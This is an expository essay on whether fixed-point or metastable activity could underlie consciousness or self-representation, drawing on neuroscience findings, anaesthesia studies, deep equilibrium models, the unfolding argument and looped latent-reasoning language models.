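A pattern of activity can last without being an attractor. In the 2025 review *Dynamical properties and mechanisms of metastability*, Kalel Rossi and colleagues found many definitions of metastability in neuroscience and extracted a simple one, in which a metastable regime is a long-lived but transient period of activity whose dynamics distinguish it from what comes before and after.

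The single unit shows how this can happen when its constant input c is 0.54, just past the value at which its negative fixed point disappears. A unit that starts at −0.96 then cannot settle at a negative value, but it takes 42 updates to become positive. Between steps 10 and 30 it moves only from −0.74 to −0.66, changing by less than 0.004 per step at its slowest, so a reading at step 20 could easily suggest that it had settled. It then speeds up and reaches 0.98 two steps after becoming positive.

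Mikhail Rabinovich, a physicist, and colleagues including the neuroscientist Gilles Laurent proposed in 2001 that groups of neurons can compete without any group winning for good. Suppose three groups have activities a₁, a₂ and a₃, and

da₁/dt = a₁(1 − a₁ − 2a₂ − 0.5a₃)

The other two groups obey the same equation with the numbers rotated, so each group inhibits the next one weakly and the previous one strongly.

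1. Group 1 is active at about 1, and the other two are nearly silent.
2. Group 1 inhibits group 3 strongly, so group 3 dies away at rate 1. It inhibits group 2 only weakly, so group 2 grows at rate 0.5.
3. Once group 2 is strong enough, it silences group 1 and takes over.
4. Group 2 then gives way to group 3, and group 3 to group 1.

The state (1, 0, 0) is a saddle, an unstable fixed point that attracts the network from some directions and repels it in another. The network stays near it longer when the next group starts closer to silence. Group 2 takes over after about 9 units of time if it starts at 0.01, and after about 14 if it starts at 0.001. Without noise, each stay would last twice as long as the one before. A little noise limits the stays by keeping the silent groups from getting too close to zero. The sequence is reliable because states near the route move onto it. The network only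 passes near the saddles, although each one satisfies x = f(x) exactly.

In 2001, Ichiro Tsuda described a less orderly kind of wandering, which he and others call chaotic itinerancy. It needs a network with many units and the remains of several attractors, which still draw the state in from some directions but now let it escape in others. The state stays near one of these remains for a while in a fairly simple pattern, then escapes, moves chaotically through a larger region, and approaches another. Small differences as it escapes can change which one it visits next. Tsuda saw this as a possible mechanism for recalling one memory after another without a new cue each time, which a Hopfield network can't do once it has settled.

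In *The Metastable Brain* (2014), Emmanuelle Tognoli and J. A. Scott Kelso are concerned with how brain regions coordinate. Suppose two groups of neurons fire rhythmically at slightly different natural frequencies. A simplified version of their model follows φ, the difference between the phases of the two rhythms:

dφ/dt = δ − a sin φ

Here δ is the difference in natural frequency and a is the strength of the coupling. If a is 1 and δ is 0.5, φ settles at 30 degrees and the groups stay locked together. If δ is 1.05, there is no fixed point, because sin φ never exceeds 1. But φ changes very slowly near 90 degrees, where the fixed point disappears as δ passes 1, and it spends 77% of its time in the quarter of the cycle around that angle. So the groups almost lock, drift apart and almost lock again. Tognoli and Kelso argue that this lets regions cooperate while staying independent. *Altered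 dynamical integration/segregation balance during anesthesia-induced loss of consciousness*, a 2023 study of a monkey under ketamine or propofol, describes an emerging consensus that waking consciousness requires a varied repertoire of activity that allows both.

These three mechanisms are about brain activity in general, but Tomer Fekete and Shimon Edelman (2011), in *Towards a Computational Theory of Experience*, make a claim about consciousness. They hold that experience consists in trajectories through the space of possible activity, not in points. Part of their argument is that if an experience were a list of activity values at one moment, such as (1, 0, 0), the two silent neurons would help determine what it was like, since without them the list would be just (1). But they think inactive units can't shape a present experience. Proponents of integrated information theory reject this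 premise, since they assign an experience to the two-unit light detector even when both units are off.

A trajectory gives the theory more to work with, because changes in activity show which neurons affect which others. It also removes the problem of a conscious state that never exists all at once, since on this view an experience takes time by its nature. But it gives no reason to think that the experience represents itself. The later stages of a trajectory depend on the earlier ones just as they do in a settled episode, where that dependence wasn't enough for self-representation.

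### Odours in the locust

The locust's smell system allows a direct comparison between settled and unsettled activity. Ofer Mazor and Gilles Laurent (2005) recorded from projection neurons, which carry odour information from the antennal lobe, the first stage of processing, to the rest of the brain. They presented five odours in puffs lasting 0.3 to 10 seconds and described the response as firing rates in successive 50-millisecond bins.

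When an odour arrived, the list changed rapidly for one to two seconds. It then reached what they called a fixed point, which stayed stable for at least eight seconds if the puff lasted that long. When the odour stopped, the activity took a few seconds to return to baseline. A later study, *A spatiotemporal coding mechanism for background invariant odor recognition* (2013), gives similar figures of about 1.5 seconds after onset and 3 seconds after offset.

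All three phases differed from one odour to another, so the settled state did carry information about the odour. But the responses to different odours were furthest apart while the activity was changing, and the neurons that receive the signal responded least when it had settled. Millikan's and Shea's theories tie content to use, so on either theory the changing activity is a better candidate than the fixed point for representing the odour.

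A network whose activity keeps changing in response to an odour may still have attractors. Rabinovich and Laurent's group modelled such responses as paths between saddles. Buckley and Nowotny (2012), in *Transient dynamics between displaced fixed points*, propose instead that the odour shifts the network's fixed point, and the changing activity is the network moving to the new one. When the odour stops, the fixed point shifts back.

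Adaptation could make odours harder to tell apart as a neuron's activity settles. Suppose two odours first drive a neuron to 10 and 20 spikes per second, and adaptation then cuts both rates to a fifth. The settled rates are 2 and 4, so the difference shrinks from 10 to 2. If noise stays the same, the odours are easiest to tell apart before the neuron settles. The locust experiments weaken O'Brien and Opie's claim that only stable activity can inform the networks that receive it, but they provide no evidence about what the animal experiences, if it experiences anything.

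### Loss of consciousness

Two studies found that brain activity became more stable under anaesthesia, the reverse of what might be expected if stable activity is what makes a brain conscious. Alonso, Proekt and colleagues (2014), in *Dynamical criticality during induction of anesthesia in human ECoG recordings*, analysed signals from electrodes on the surface of people's brains as propofol took effect. Solovey, Alonso and colleagues (2015), in *Loss of Consciousness Is Associated with Stabilization of Cortical Activity*, reported the same kind of change in monkeys.

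Their method fits a simple rule, x(t+1) = Ax(t) + noise, to a short stretch of recording, where x lists the signals at all the electrodes. The eigenvalues of the matrix A show how fast disturbances fade. With one update per millisecond, a disturbance in a direction with an eigenvalue of size 0.99 takes about 69 milliseconds to halve, while at 0.9 it takes less than 7. In awake people, Alonso and colleagues found many rhythms at the edge of instability, with eigenvalues close to 1 in size. *Single-trial classification of awareness state during anesthesia by measuring critical dynamics*, a 2019 follow-up in monkeys, reports that stability rose under anaesthetics with different mechanisms and fell again as the animals woke. The researchers also trained a classifier on stability to distinguish awake from anaesthetised monkeys.

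This is less damaging to stable-state theories than it sounds. "Stable" here means that disturbances fade quickly, whereas O'Brien and Opie need patterns that stay constant for tens of milliseconds. Activity lasts in directions with an eigenvalue near 1, as it does along a ring of fixed points. So a brain near the edge of instability may hold its patterns for longer than a more stable one. However, the patterns in these recordings were mostly rhythms, which aren't constant rates of firing even when they last.

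Eisen, Kozachkov and colleagues found the opposite with the same drug in *Propofol anesthesia destabilizes neural dynamics across cortex* (2023 preprint). They recorded from about 250 electrodes in four cortical areas of two macaques. Because these electrodes record only a small part of the brain's activity, they combined each signal's present value with its recent history before estimating stability. By this measure, activity was less stable when the animals were unconscious.

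They tested the method on simulated networks whose stability they knew, using 10 of 1,024 units. Its estimates correlated at 0.993 with the true values, compared with 0.714 for the kind of simple rule that the earlier studies used. This is a good but not decisive reason to prefer the new method, because they fitted the simple rule to a long stretch of data, whereas Alonso and colleagues used short ones. Surface electrodes and electrodes inside the cortex may also pick up different activity.

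Responses to sounds support the newer result. Trafton's *Three anesthesia drugs all have the same effect in the brain* reports that in the propofol study, at higher doses the brain took longer to return to its baseline after a tone. In 2026 the same group reported that ketamine and dexmedetomidine, which act on different receptors, destabilise the brain in the same way. So both sides claim that their result holds across drugs.

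Part of the disagreement may be about which state has lost its stability. In the model in *Anesthetic action on the transmission delay between cortex and thalamus* (2017), propofol shrinks the range of conditions under which the waking resting state is stable. The brain could then leave that state and settle into a different stable one. Recordings from volunteers fit the first step, the waking state's loss of stability. *Cellular and Microcircuit Mechanisms of Anesthetic Disruption of Conscious-State Organization* (2026) reports that as propofol increased, some of their brain activity slowed in the way that systems do near a tipping point, before communication across the brain declined.

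A finding about seeing favours stable-state theories more than either result about anaesthesia does. Schurger, Sarigiannidis and Dehaene (2015), in *Cortical Activity is More Stable When Sensory Stimuli are Consciously Perceived*, compared trials on which people did and didn't see the same kind of stimulus. When people saw it, activity varied less, and at about the same time the pattern became more stable within each trial. Stability alone was enough to classify single trials as seen or unseen, and differences in signal strength didn't explain the result. In patients with disorders of consciousness who heard sounds, the same measure varied with their diagnosed level of consciousness.

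This measures the constancy of a pattern, which is roughly what O'Brien and Opie care about. But Schurger and colleagues interpret it as a transient stabilisation of networks across the brain, and compare it to a decision. That would fit a metastable brain as well as one with attractors, since the unit with c = 0.54 also has a period when it hardly changes. Their result would count against metastable or chaotic activity only if the pattern would have lasted indefinitely without new input, which the experiment didn't test.

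### Whether a state is fixed depends on the description

A state that a network is passing through can't satisfy x = f(x), because if it did, the network would stay there until noise or new input moved it. So on the rival theories, conscious activity doesn't satisfy the equation. A defender of fixed points can answer that something else about the activity is still fixed.

One candidate is the whole set of states that the network visits. Consider the rule

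x(t+1) = 4x(t)(1 − x(t))

Starting from 0.2, the rule gives 0.64, 0.92, 0.29, 0.82 and so on, and from almost any start between 0 and 1 the sequence never repeats. Yet applying the rule to every number from 0 to 1 gives back all the numbers from 0 to 1, so the set as a whole stays the same while the activity keeps changing.

This preserves the equation but makes it trivial. Any network with a continuous update rule and bounded activity eventually approaches some set that maps onto itself, and so does the standard simplified model of the weather. Ravuri (2011), in *Foundations for Understanding and Building Conscious Systems using Stable Parallel Looped Dynamics*, bases a theory of consciousness on what he calls fixed sets, which represent truths because truths don't change. He says that any stable system of parallel loops has such sets, so he adds a further condition for consciousness, a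 self-sustaining "membrane" of them. It is also unclear what would be conscious, since the network is in only one state of the set at a time and has yet to visit most of the others.

A cycle, like that of the two alternating units, becomes a fixed point if we sample it once per period. The same would be true of a language model whose repeated layers alternated between two hidden states. A system can also keep changing while some property of it stays constant, as when two locked rhythms keep running with a phase difference of 30 degrees. In the long run, the chaotic rule spends a third of its time below 0.25, a third between 0.25 and 0.75, and a third above. If we started many copies with the same distribution of values that one copy shows over a long run, every copy would keep moving but the distribution would stay the same.

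A network's firing rates can be constant while the timing of its spikes never repeats, so whether the network is settled depends on which of the two we consider. Likewise, whether the silent memory in the model by Mongillo and colleagues is settled depends on whether we count the model's connection strengths.

Relabeling a network's states one-to-one, with labels that stay the same over time, doesn't change which states are fixed points. What counts as fixed changes only if we change the time step, let the labels change over time, leave out some variables, or switch from states to sets or proportions. For a simulated network, the program determines these choices, but a brain has spikes, rates, phases and connection strengths, and none of these is obviously the real state.

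The choice of variables therefore raises the same problem as the choice of time step for the idea that a state represents itself by being fixed. The best solution is to base the description on how other cells in the brain read the activity, an approach that follows from Dennett and Westbury's point about sampling. The locust's projection neurons fire in step with a rhythm of about 20 cycles per second, and the cells that read them respond mainly during a short part of each cycle. The activity those cells sample is constant if it repeats in every cycle, even though it changes all the time.

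On this proposal, a network's state is fixed only relative to a reader. The state would then be about itself only if the reader used its constancy as a sign of the network's own condition. The reader cells in the locust apparently don't, since they respond least when their input is constant, and they pass on information about the odour.

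## Deep equilibrium models

In a deep equilibrium model, the designers specify the update map f and define the output as a state that f leaves unchanged, so the output satisfies the fixed-point equation by definition. Whether brain activity counts as fixed, by contrast, depends on which variables and time step we use to describe it. Deep equilibrium models are therefore the clearest case for asking whether satisfying the equation makes a state represent itself.

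An ordinary deep network passes its input through a set number of layers, each with its own weights. Some networks repeat one layer instead, with the same weights each time, and do about as well. Bai, Kolter and Koltun (2019), in *Deep Equilibrium Models*, asked what such a network approaches as the number of repeats grows without limit. They observed that each repeat tended to change the state less than the one before, and proposed skipping the repeats and solving for the state at which the changes stop:

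z* = f(z*, x)

Here x is the input, such as a passage of text, and z is the layer's state. Every update uses x, just as every update of the single unit uses the constant input c.

### Solving for the state

If the state is one number, we can define f(z, x) = wz + x, where w is a weight that training can adjust. With w = 0.5 and x = 1, repeated updates from 0 give 1, 1.5, 1.75 and so on, approaching 2. Solving z = 0.5z + 1 also gives z = 2, and in general z* = x/(1 − w) for w ≠ 1. With some other weights, such as w = 2, this formula still gives a fixed point, but repeated updates from 0 move away from it.

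| Weight w | Repeated updates from 0, with x = 1 | Solution by algebra |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1, 1.5, 1.75, 1.875, … | 2 |
| −1 | 1, 0, 1, 0, … | 0.5 |
| 2 | 1, 3, 7, 15, … | −1 |
| 1 | 1, 2, 3, 4, … | None |

A real layer has thousands of units and a nonlinear f, so its fixed point can't be found with algebra. Bai and his co-authors use a root-finder, a procedure that looks for the point where g(z) = f(z, x) − z equals zero. The best-known root-finder is Newton's method, which computes g and its slope at the current guess and moves to where a straight line with that slope would reach zero. For w = 2, g(0) is 1 and the slope is 1, so the first step goes from 0 to −1, the exact solution. Their root-finder is Broyden's method, which works similarly but estimates the slopes from earlier guesses to save computation.

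Something similar to the second row of the table happened in a real transformer, the standard kind of language model. After 12 passes through the training data, repeating the model's layer tended to make its state oscillate around the fixed point, while the solver still reached it.

On WikiText-103, a collection of over 100 million words, a deep equilibrium model with 110 million parameters had a perplexity of 23.2, compared with 23.6 for an ordinary transformer of the same size. Perplexity measures how poorly a model predicts the next word, so lower is better. The equilibrium model needed 3.7 GB of memory in training instead of 9.0 GB, but it was 2.8 times slower to train and 1.8 times slower to use. The solver stops once the residual falls below a tolerance, which was a thousand times looser after training, so even in this model the computed state satisfies the equation only approximately.

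### Training without the path

To train an ordinary network, a computer stores the activity of every layer and works backwards through them to find how each weight affected the output. An equilibrium model needs only the final state. If w changes slightly, z* has to change too, so that the equation still holds. Differentiating both sides of the equation gives

dz*/dw = ∂f/∂w + J (dz*/dw), so dz*/dw = (I − J)⁻¹ ∂f/∂w

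where J is the Jacobian of f with respect to the state, measured at z*, and I is the identity matrix. Multiplying the result by the slope of the training error with respect to z* gives the correction for the weight. This is implicit differentiation. In the example, J is 0.5 and ∂f/∂w is z* = 2, so dz*/dw = 2/0.5 = 4. Raising w from 0.5 to 0.51 does raise the solution by about 0.04, from 2 to 2.04.

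The formula does not depend on how the solver found z*. It works even for w = 2, where repeated updates move away from the solution. The formula gives a slope of 1 there, and raising w to 2.01 moves the solution from −1 to about −0.99. A designer could therefore train a model on a state that the model's layer would never settle into.

### When there is one solution, and whether the start matters

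A layer has no solution when w = 1, and a nonlinear layer can have several, as tanh(2z) does. *Solve the Loop* (Fein-Ashley and Rashidinejad, 2026) uses Banach's theorem to guarantee exactly one solution within a region of states. The theorem requires the layer to map the region into itself and to multiply distances there by at most L, where L is below 1. In the example L is |w|, so the condition holds for w = 0.5 and fails for w = −1 and w = 2, although each of those has exactly one solution.

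They acknowledge that nothing guarantees a trained transformer layer meets the condition, although they generally found that theirs did. They argue that training helps, because the factor (I − J)⁻¹ grows without limit as the layer approaches the point where contraction fails. At w = 0.99, for example, dz*/dw is 10,000. But this growth creates a barrier only near w = 1. At w = −1, where the updates start to oscillate, the factor is just 0.5. A large training step could also jump over the barrier.

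If a layer contracts everywhere, the starting state has no effect on the result. Anil, Pokle and colleagues (2022), in *Path Independent Equilibrium Models Can Better Exploit Test-Time Computation*, call a system path independent if it tends to reach the same steady-state behaviour from any start, given enough computation. They tested equilibrium models on problems harder than those in training, which take more iterations to solve, and found that more path-independent models did better. Training that encouraged path independence improved results on these problems, and training that penalised it made them worse, so the link is probably causal.

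A path-independent state retains nothing about where it started, so any information it has about x must come from x acting on the updates. Fein-Ashley and Rashidinejad tested this with a module that refines a first guess at the next token (a word or part of a word). Only 12.4% of tokens converged when they used the guess just as the starting state, compared with 99.7% when they added it at every update. A path-independent state carries information about its input, but it can't serve as a record of its own earlier states.

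### Reaching the state without settling

A solver can find a fixed point that the network would move away from. For example, iterating a single unit with f(z) = tanh(2z) from 0.1 takes it to about 0.96. Newton's method, started from the same point, goes to −0.006 and then almost exactly to 0, which also satisfies z = f(z) but is unstable.

A network can also learn to produce the answer directly. In Fein-Ashley and Rashidinejad's Attractor Models, an ordinary feedforward transformer, the backbone, proposes a state, and a smaller module solves for a fixed point near it. Training adjusts both parts. They found that the backbone's proposals moved towards the fixed point until the solver had almost nothing left to do, which they call equilibrium internalization. With the solver removed, their models of 140, 370 and 770 million parameters matched or beat Parcae, a looped language model, at the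 same sizes with eight loops. (A looped language model applies the same block of layers repeatedly before it emits a token, and whether such models converge is a separate question.)

Parcae is a different model, so this comparison doesn't show that the backbone learned to do the work of eight loops. The better evidence is that each Attractor Model did about as well without its solver as with it. This is less surprising for the largest one, whose backbone has 35 of the 37 layers. The paper also reports that the number of solver steps fell to the minimum during training, but the minimum was set at six or eight, so this shows only that six or eight steps were enough.

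Huang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Looped Models Done Right*, trained a second network to predict the final state of a looped model. Their looped models run five loops and approximately reach a fixed point. While the model reads the prompt, the second network, a block of two layers, replaces the loops, and the original block then processes its prediction once. The model still runs all five loops for each token of its answer. The table gives the time to read a batch of eight prompts of about 8,000 tokens each, and the average accuracy on seven tests of language and knowledge.

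| Parameters | Five loops | Student | Two loops |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 million | 195 ms, 41.7% | 126 ms, 40.6% | 131 ms, 40.1% |
| 400 million | 496 ms, 49.1% | 299 ms, 46.8% | 304 ms, 45.9% |
| 1.6 billion | 1,482 ms, 60.0% | 830 ms, 55.5% | 849 ms, 55.0% |

The student was up to 1.79 times faster, but it lost more accuracy as the models grew. On grade-school maths problems, the largest model's accuracy fell from 47.9% to 32.9%. The student was also only slightly better than stopping the original model after two loops, and each result comes from a single training run. The prediction is therefore an imperfect substitute for the end state, but the errors come from imperfect training, and a better student would produce nearly the same state without looping.

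### Feedforward networks as fixed points

Even a network with no loops and no equation to solve reaches a fixed point if we treat the values of all its layers as one state. Hershey, Paffenroth and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking the Relationship between Recurrent and Non-Recurrent Neural Networks*, write such a network as a single map that keeps the input fixed and updates every layer at once, each from the layer before it. For example, if three layers compute a = x + 1, b = 2a and c = b − 3, the input is 1, and all three layers start at an arbitrary value of 9, then the first update gives (a, b, c) = (2, 18, 6), the second gives (2, 4, 15), and the third gives (2, 4, 1), which further updates leave unchanged.

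| Update | x | a | b | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 9 | 9 | 9 |
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 18 | 6 |
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 4 | 15 |
| 3 | 1 | 2 | 4 | 1 |
| 4 | 1 | 2 | 4 | 1 |

With the input held constant, the state stops changing after three updates, one for each layer, and reaches the same fixed point from any starting state. The last layer then holds the network's ordinary output. This fixed point is more stable than any in a typical recurrent network, because a disturbance to the layers disappears completely within three updates. If the input is removed after the first update, the network still reaches a fixed point, but it is the same one for every input.

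The defender of self-representing fixed points earlier excluded a unit with no connection to itself by requiring that f depend on the state and be able to change it. The three-layer map meets both requirements because b depends on a and the map changes most states. The defender could also require each part of the state to affect itself through a loop. That would exclude the feedforward network, but it is a condition on the wiring, not on the equation. It also raises a well-known problem for theories that tie consciousness to loops.

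### The unfolding argument

Integrated information theory and Lamme's recurrent processing theory are causal structure theories, which identify consciousness with a pattern of causes and effects inside a system. According to *From the Phenomenology to the Mechanisms of Consciousness*, integrated information theory implies that feedforward networks are not conscious, because the rest of the network never affects the input layer and the output layer never affects the rest of the network. *From cacophony to hierarchy* (2026) uses recurrent processing theory to predict that purely feedforward AI systems will also remain unconscious, however intelligent they become.

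Doerig, Schurger and colleagues (2019) conclude in *The unfolding argument* that such theories are either false or outside science. Their argument, which is also the basis for the test applied to Grossberg's theory, has four premises.

1. A science of consciousness relies on physical measurements, including what people report about their experience.
2. For any recurrent network there is a feedforward network that gives the same outputs for the same inputs.
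3. No experiment can distinguish two such networks unless it measures their internal workings.
4. Internal workings can't be the initial evidence that a system is conscious, because their relation to consciousness is what the science is trying to discover.

If a causal structure theorist accepts that the feedforward network is conscious, the theory is false. If not, no experiment could support that verdict.

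The one-number layer illustrates the second premise. Five updates with w = 0.5 and x = 1 give 1.9375. Five separate units in a row give the same value if each adds x to half the value of the unit before it. *Time consciousness* points out that unfolding adds layers in space, not in time, so the two systems differ in how they compute but not in when. A single unit that multiplies x by 2 is enough to give the equilibrium itself.

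Some replies concern how exact the equivalence is. *Integrated world modeling theory expanded* says that unfolding a brain-sized network over even a few hundred milliseconds might take more than astronomical resources, and that unfolded systems tend to diverge from the originals when someone intervenes on them. In the example, cutting the loop's feedback connection lowers its output to 1, while cutting the connection between the first and second of the five units lowers the unfolded version's output only to 1.875. But the third premise already allows that measuring or altering the insides can tell the systems apart, and the cut shows which one has a loop without showing which one has an experience.

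The objection about resources also doesn't apply to every case. *Integrated Information Theory and Isomorphic Feed-Forward Philosophical Zombies* (2019) considers feedforward systems with the same number of states as their counterparts with feedback, and the same transitions between them. Relabelling states one-to-one preserves fixed points, so each fixed point of one system corresponds to a fixed point of the other. Yet integrated information theory gives the feedforward system a Φ of zero, so on that theory being at a fixed point can't be what makes a state conscious. Albantakis and colleagues accept that an unconscious feedforward system could reproduce any behaviour of a conscious one. They also describe a system at a fixed point as dynamically "dead", but allow that it may have an experience.

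A second reply is that the argument describes function too coarsely. According to *When philosophical nuance matters*, both theories allow non-biological systems to be conscious if they have the right abstract network structure, so they may be compatible with functionalism, the view that mental states depend on what a system does, not what it is made of. On this reading, two systems with the same outputs can still differ in function. *On the utility of toy models for theories of consciousness* (2025) mentions a related proposal to treat recurrence as a feature of the algorithm rather than of the physical wiring. The five units in a row might then count as recurrent, because they carry out the same steps as the loop, but the unit that doubles x would not.

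The fourth premise seems to be the weakest. If reports showed that people's experiences come and go with recurrent activity in their brains, that would be some reason to expect no experience in a system without it. But this evidence comes from brains, and extending it to an unfolded network is a judgement that no report from the network could confirm or refute. The premise is also too broad, because a large enough table of answers could match the reports of a system with a global workspace too.

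Herzog, Schurger and Doerig (2022), in *First-person experience cannot rescue causal structure theories from the unfolding argument*, reply that if consciousness can vary while everything a person says stays the same, we can't trust what people say about their experience. Integrated information theory takes its axioms from such reports, so accepting the theory undermines the basis for its axioms. This objection applies to anyone who holds that people's reports and experience could diverge, but a theorist can say that they diverge only in unusual systems. Schurger also co-wrote a 2025 preprint on a caveat to the unfolding argument involving plasticity, a network's capacity to change as it learns. *A Disproof of Large Language Model Consciousness* cites the preprint.

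### What the equation leaves open

Anyone who defends self-representing fixed points faces a version of the same choice. The value 2 satisfies z = 0.5z + 1 whether it came from a loop, a solver, a trained student or a unit that doubles its input. It also satisfies z = z² − 2, and every number satisfies some equation of this kind. If satisfying the equation were enough for self-representation, the doubling unit's output would represent itself, even though no process ever applied f to it.

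One reply is that the state would stay the same *if* f acted on it. But this is only a disposition, like the availability Carruthers relies on. Levine's objection to Carruthers applies here too, because the doubling unit has no actual feature that corresponds to f.

The defender could instead require that the network's own feedback produced the state and now maintains it. That excludes the solver, the student and the feedforward network, and fits Kriegel's idea of a whole whose parts depend on one another. But the requirement concerns the state's history and causes, which the equation doesn't describe. It would also exclude Bai et al.'s equilibrium models, since their solver finds the state and the layer never has to maintain it. And if the self-representation is supposed to make the state conscious, the defender is committed to a causal structure theory and has to answer the unfolding argument.

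Under theories that tie a state's content to its use, z* is about the text, because the rest of a deep equilibrium model uses it to predict the next word. The solver does use a fact about the state itself, since it stops when the residual is small, but the solver is part of the program that runs the layer, not part of the layer. A network that measured its own residual and acted on the result would come closer to representing its own state.

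## Language models and reasoners that iterate on a latent state

Several recent systems apply the same layers to their own hidden state many times before they give an answer, whereas a deep equilibrium model can skip this loop and solve for the end state. Researchers call the looped process latent reasoning because its intermediate steps are activity values and not text. Training shapes each pass to improve on the previous result. If a loop can give a network states that are about its own states, these systems are a good place to look for such states.

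### What goes into each pass

An ordinary language model can reason by writing out steps as text and reading them back as input. In Coconut, which Shibo Hao and colleagues introduced in 2024, the model instead feeds its final hidden state back in as if it were the next word. It does this a fixed number of times before it starts to write. Each of these "continuous thoughts" takes a new position in the sequence. The question and the earlier thoughts remain in the sequence, so the model can attend to all of them at every step. *Stabilizing Recurrent Dynamics for Test-Time Scalable Latent Reasoning in Looped Language Models* (Yang, Han and colleagues, 2026) therefore groups Coconut with written reasoning, as a method that lengthens the sequence.

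Looped language models instead do more computation on each token. In Huginn, a 2025 model with 3.5 billion parameters, two opening layers turn the text into a list of values e. The loop starts from a random state and repeats a block of four layers. Each pass takes the current state and e and outputs a new state. Two closing layers turn the final state into a prediction of the next token. In Ouro, a ByteDance model from the same year, all the layers belong to the loop. The loop starts from the tokens themselves, and each pass receives only the previous pass's output.

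The Hierarchical Reasoning Model (HRM), also from 2025, is a much smaller network of 27 million parameters that solves puzzles such as Sudoku and mazes. *Dynamical Systems Theory Behind a Hierarchical Reasoning Model* (Es'kin and Smorkalov, 2026) sets out its equations. A fast module updates at every step, using its own state, the state of a slow module, and the puzzle. The slow module updates once every few steps, using the two states but not the puzzle, and an output layer reads the answer from the slow module's state. The model then starts another round from the states it ended with.

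HRM's best-known successor, the Tiny Recursive Model, uses one small network to update both a draft answer and a scratch state. The network first updates the scratch state several times, using the puzzle, the draft and the current scratch state. It then updates the draft using only the old draft and the scratch state.

The Continuous Thought Machine, which Luke Darlow and colleagues at Sakana AI published in 2025, keeps more of its past activity. At each internal step, a shared network combines the neurons' current activity with the data the model is attending to and sends each neuron a signal. Each neuron's own small network then computes that neuron's next activity from the last several signals. The model compares the activity histories of pairs of neurons and uses the result both to answer and to choose what to attend to next. It doesn't need to settle into a fixed point, because its output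 depends on how the activity changes over time.

### Which loops converge

Blayney, Arroyo and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Analysis of Looped Reasoning Language Models*, ran four looped models for 128 passes on 256 grade-school maths problems. After each layer, they measured how far the state was from where the same layer had left it on the 128th pass. This distance shrank quickly in three models, but Ouro's state kept drifting.

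| Model | Layers before, in and after the loop | Passes in training | Text re-enters at each pass | Converges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Huginn | 2, 4, 2 | 32 | Yes | Yes |
| Retrofitted Llama | 4, 6, 4 | 32 | Yes | Yes |
| Parcae | 6, 6, 6 | 8 | Yes | Yes |
| Ouro | 0, 24, 0 | 4 | No | No |

(The retrofitted Llama is an ordinary language model that other researchers retrained to repeat its middle layers.)

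Even in the models that converge, the state keeps changing within each pass, because each layer reaches its own fixed point. Suppose a block has two layers, and the first halves the state while the second adds 1. A state of 2 becomes 1 after the first layer and 2 again after the second. The state is fixed if we count each pass as one step, but it cycles if we count each layer as one step. Both are natural steps of the program, so the program doesn't determine which description is right.

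The table suggests that a loop converges when the text is fed in again at every pass (input injection). But Ouro also differs from the others in its number of layers and in where it normalises its activity (rescales it to a standard size). Blayney and colleagues therefore tested untrained 12-layer models with and without injection. Every version was unstable without injection, and most converged with it, but the version with Ouro's normalisation did not. Ouro's instability therefore probably comes from both its lack of injection and where it normalises.

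Injection helps because it sends the old state through a learned matrix, which usually shrinks it. If we ignore the nonlinear part of the block, each pass multiplies the state by a matrix A and adds a term for the text. Without injection, A leaves the state unchanged, like the one-number layer with w = 1, so differences between states don't shrink. With injection, the largest eigenvalue of A in the retrofitted Llama is 0.48, so by this rough measure only about 0.3% of a difference remains after eight passes.

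To isolate this factor, Blayney et al. ran a second experiment in which they replaced A in a small Parcae model with a single number and trained versions with different values, using at most 16 passes in training. With the number set to 1, the state kept growing and predictions got worse beyond the training depth, while both stayed steady at 0.25.

Injection also affects what a settled state can represent. With injection, Huginn can lose all information about its random starting state and still end in a state that depends on the text. In Ouro, the text only sets the starting state, so the loop has to retain some information about that state, either by having many attractors or by not settling.

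### Uneven settling

Tokens in the same text converge after different numbers of passes. Huang and colleagues counted a token in Huginn as converged once each further pass changed its state by less than 2%. Some later tokens converged before earlier ones, and a token's position correlated only weakly (0.14) with the number of passes it needed.

They also tested whether the path to the end state matters. A looped model processes each new token using stored information about the earlier tokens, normally a separate record from each pass. When they kept only the record from the last pass, Huginn's accuracy on maths problems barely changed, but Ouro's collapsed. Training explains much of the difference. A model of Huginn's kind with 1.6 billion parameters, trained always to run the same number of passes, fell from 50.6% to 21.2% accuracy with only the final records. So for a model that converges,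 the intermediate states of earlier tokens contribute little to accuracy.

Ouro becomes less accurate when it loops too many times. On grade-school maths, Yang and colleagues found that its accuracy had dropped by about 20% from its peak after eight passes. A training method that pushes the state towards a stable fixed point cut the drop to about 8% and raised the peak. But stability did not guarantee correct answers. In small models that they trained to add four-digit numbers, normalising the state after adding each update kept it bounded, but the models settled into states that gave wrong sums. Normalising only the update kept the sums right for longer, but the state then grew without limit.

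In Huginn, the latent states of a few tokens circle or drift instead of settling. Blayney and his co-authors found this in 0.02% of tokens when the maths problem came without a system prompt, the standing instructions that precede a user's question. A long prompt that described Huginn's character, including its "honest reflection", raised the figure to 0.14%, while an equally long prompt of meaningless padding gave 0.05%. The description of the model had the largest effect, which might hint at self-representation, but they didn't try an equally long text on another subject, and they chose the thresholds for "settled" by eye.

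### Stable wrong answers

HRM's training depends on the assumption that the model's state stops changing once it has found the answer. Under implicit differentiation, the exact correction to a weight includes the factor (I − J)⁻¹, but HRM's training leaves this factor out. In the one-number layer with w = 0.5, leaving it out would give a correction of 2 instead of 4. The shortcut is accurate only if the state is at a fixed point and J is small there.

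Ren and Liu (2026) tested the assumption in *Are Your Reasoning Models Reasoning or Guessing?*. On the very hard puzzles in Sudoku-Extreme, HRM kept the right answer whenever it found one. But on very easy puzzles, made by blanking one row or just one cell of a finished grid, it held the right answer only about 75% of the time. It sometimes failed from start to finish on a grid with one empty cell, since nothing in its design stops it from overwriting the given digits.

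They attribute the drift to HRM having trained only on very hard puzzles, which gave it little practice at leaving a nearly finished grid alone. When they added an easier copy of each training puzzle, with some of the blanks filled in, the drift disappeared.

On hard puzzles, HRM's error usually stays flat for many updates and then falls to zero almost at once. During the flat stretch the state often lingers near a false attractor, and in some runs it never leaves. To map one puzzle, Ren and Liu started the model from many states. Starts closer to the correct attractor reached the solution in one or two updates, while starts closer to the false one stayed near it for a long time or never left. The false attractor's grid broke fewer Sudoku rules than most grids around it, so the model had to pass through grids that broke slightly more rules to reach the solution.

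HRM's stable wrong answers resemble false memories in a Hopfield network. However, a Hopfield network's cue only sets its starting state, while HRM receives the puzzle again at every update. HRM can therefore stay fixed on a wrong answer even though its input contains everything needed to show that the answer is wrong.

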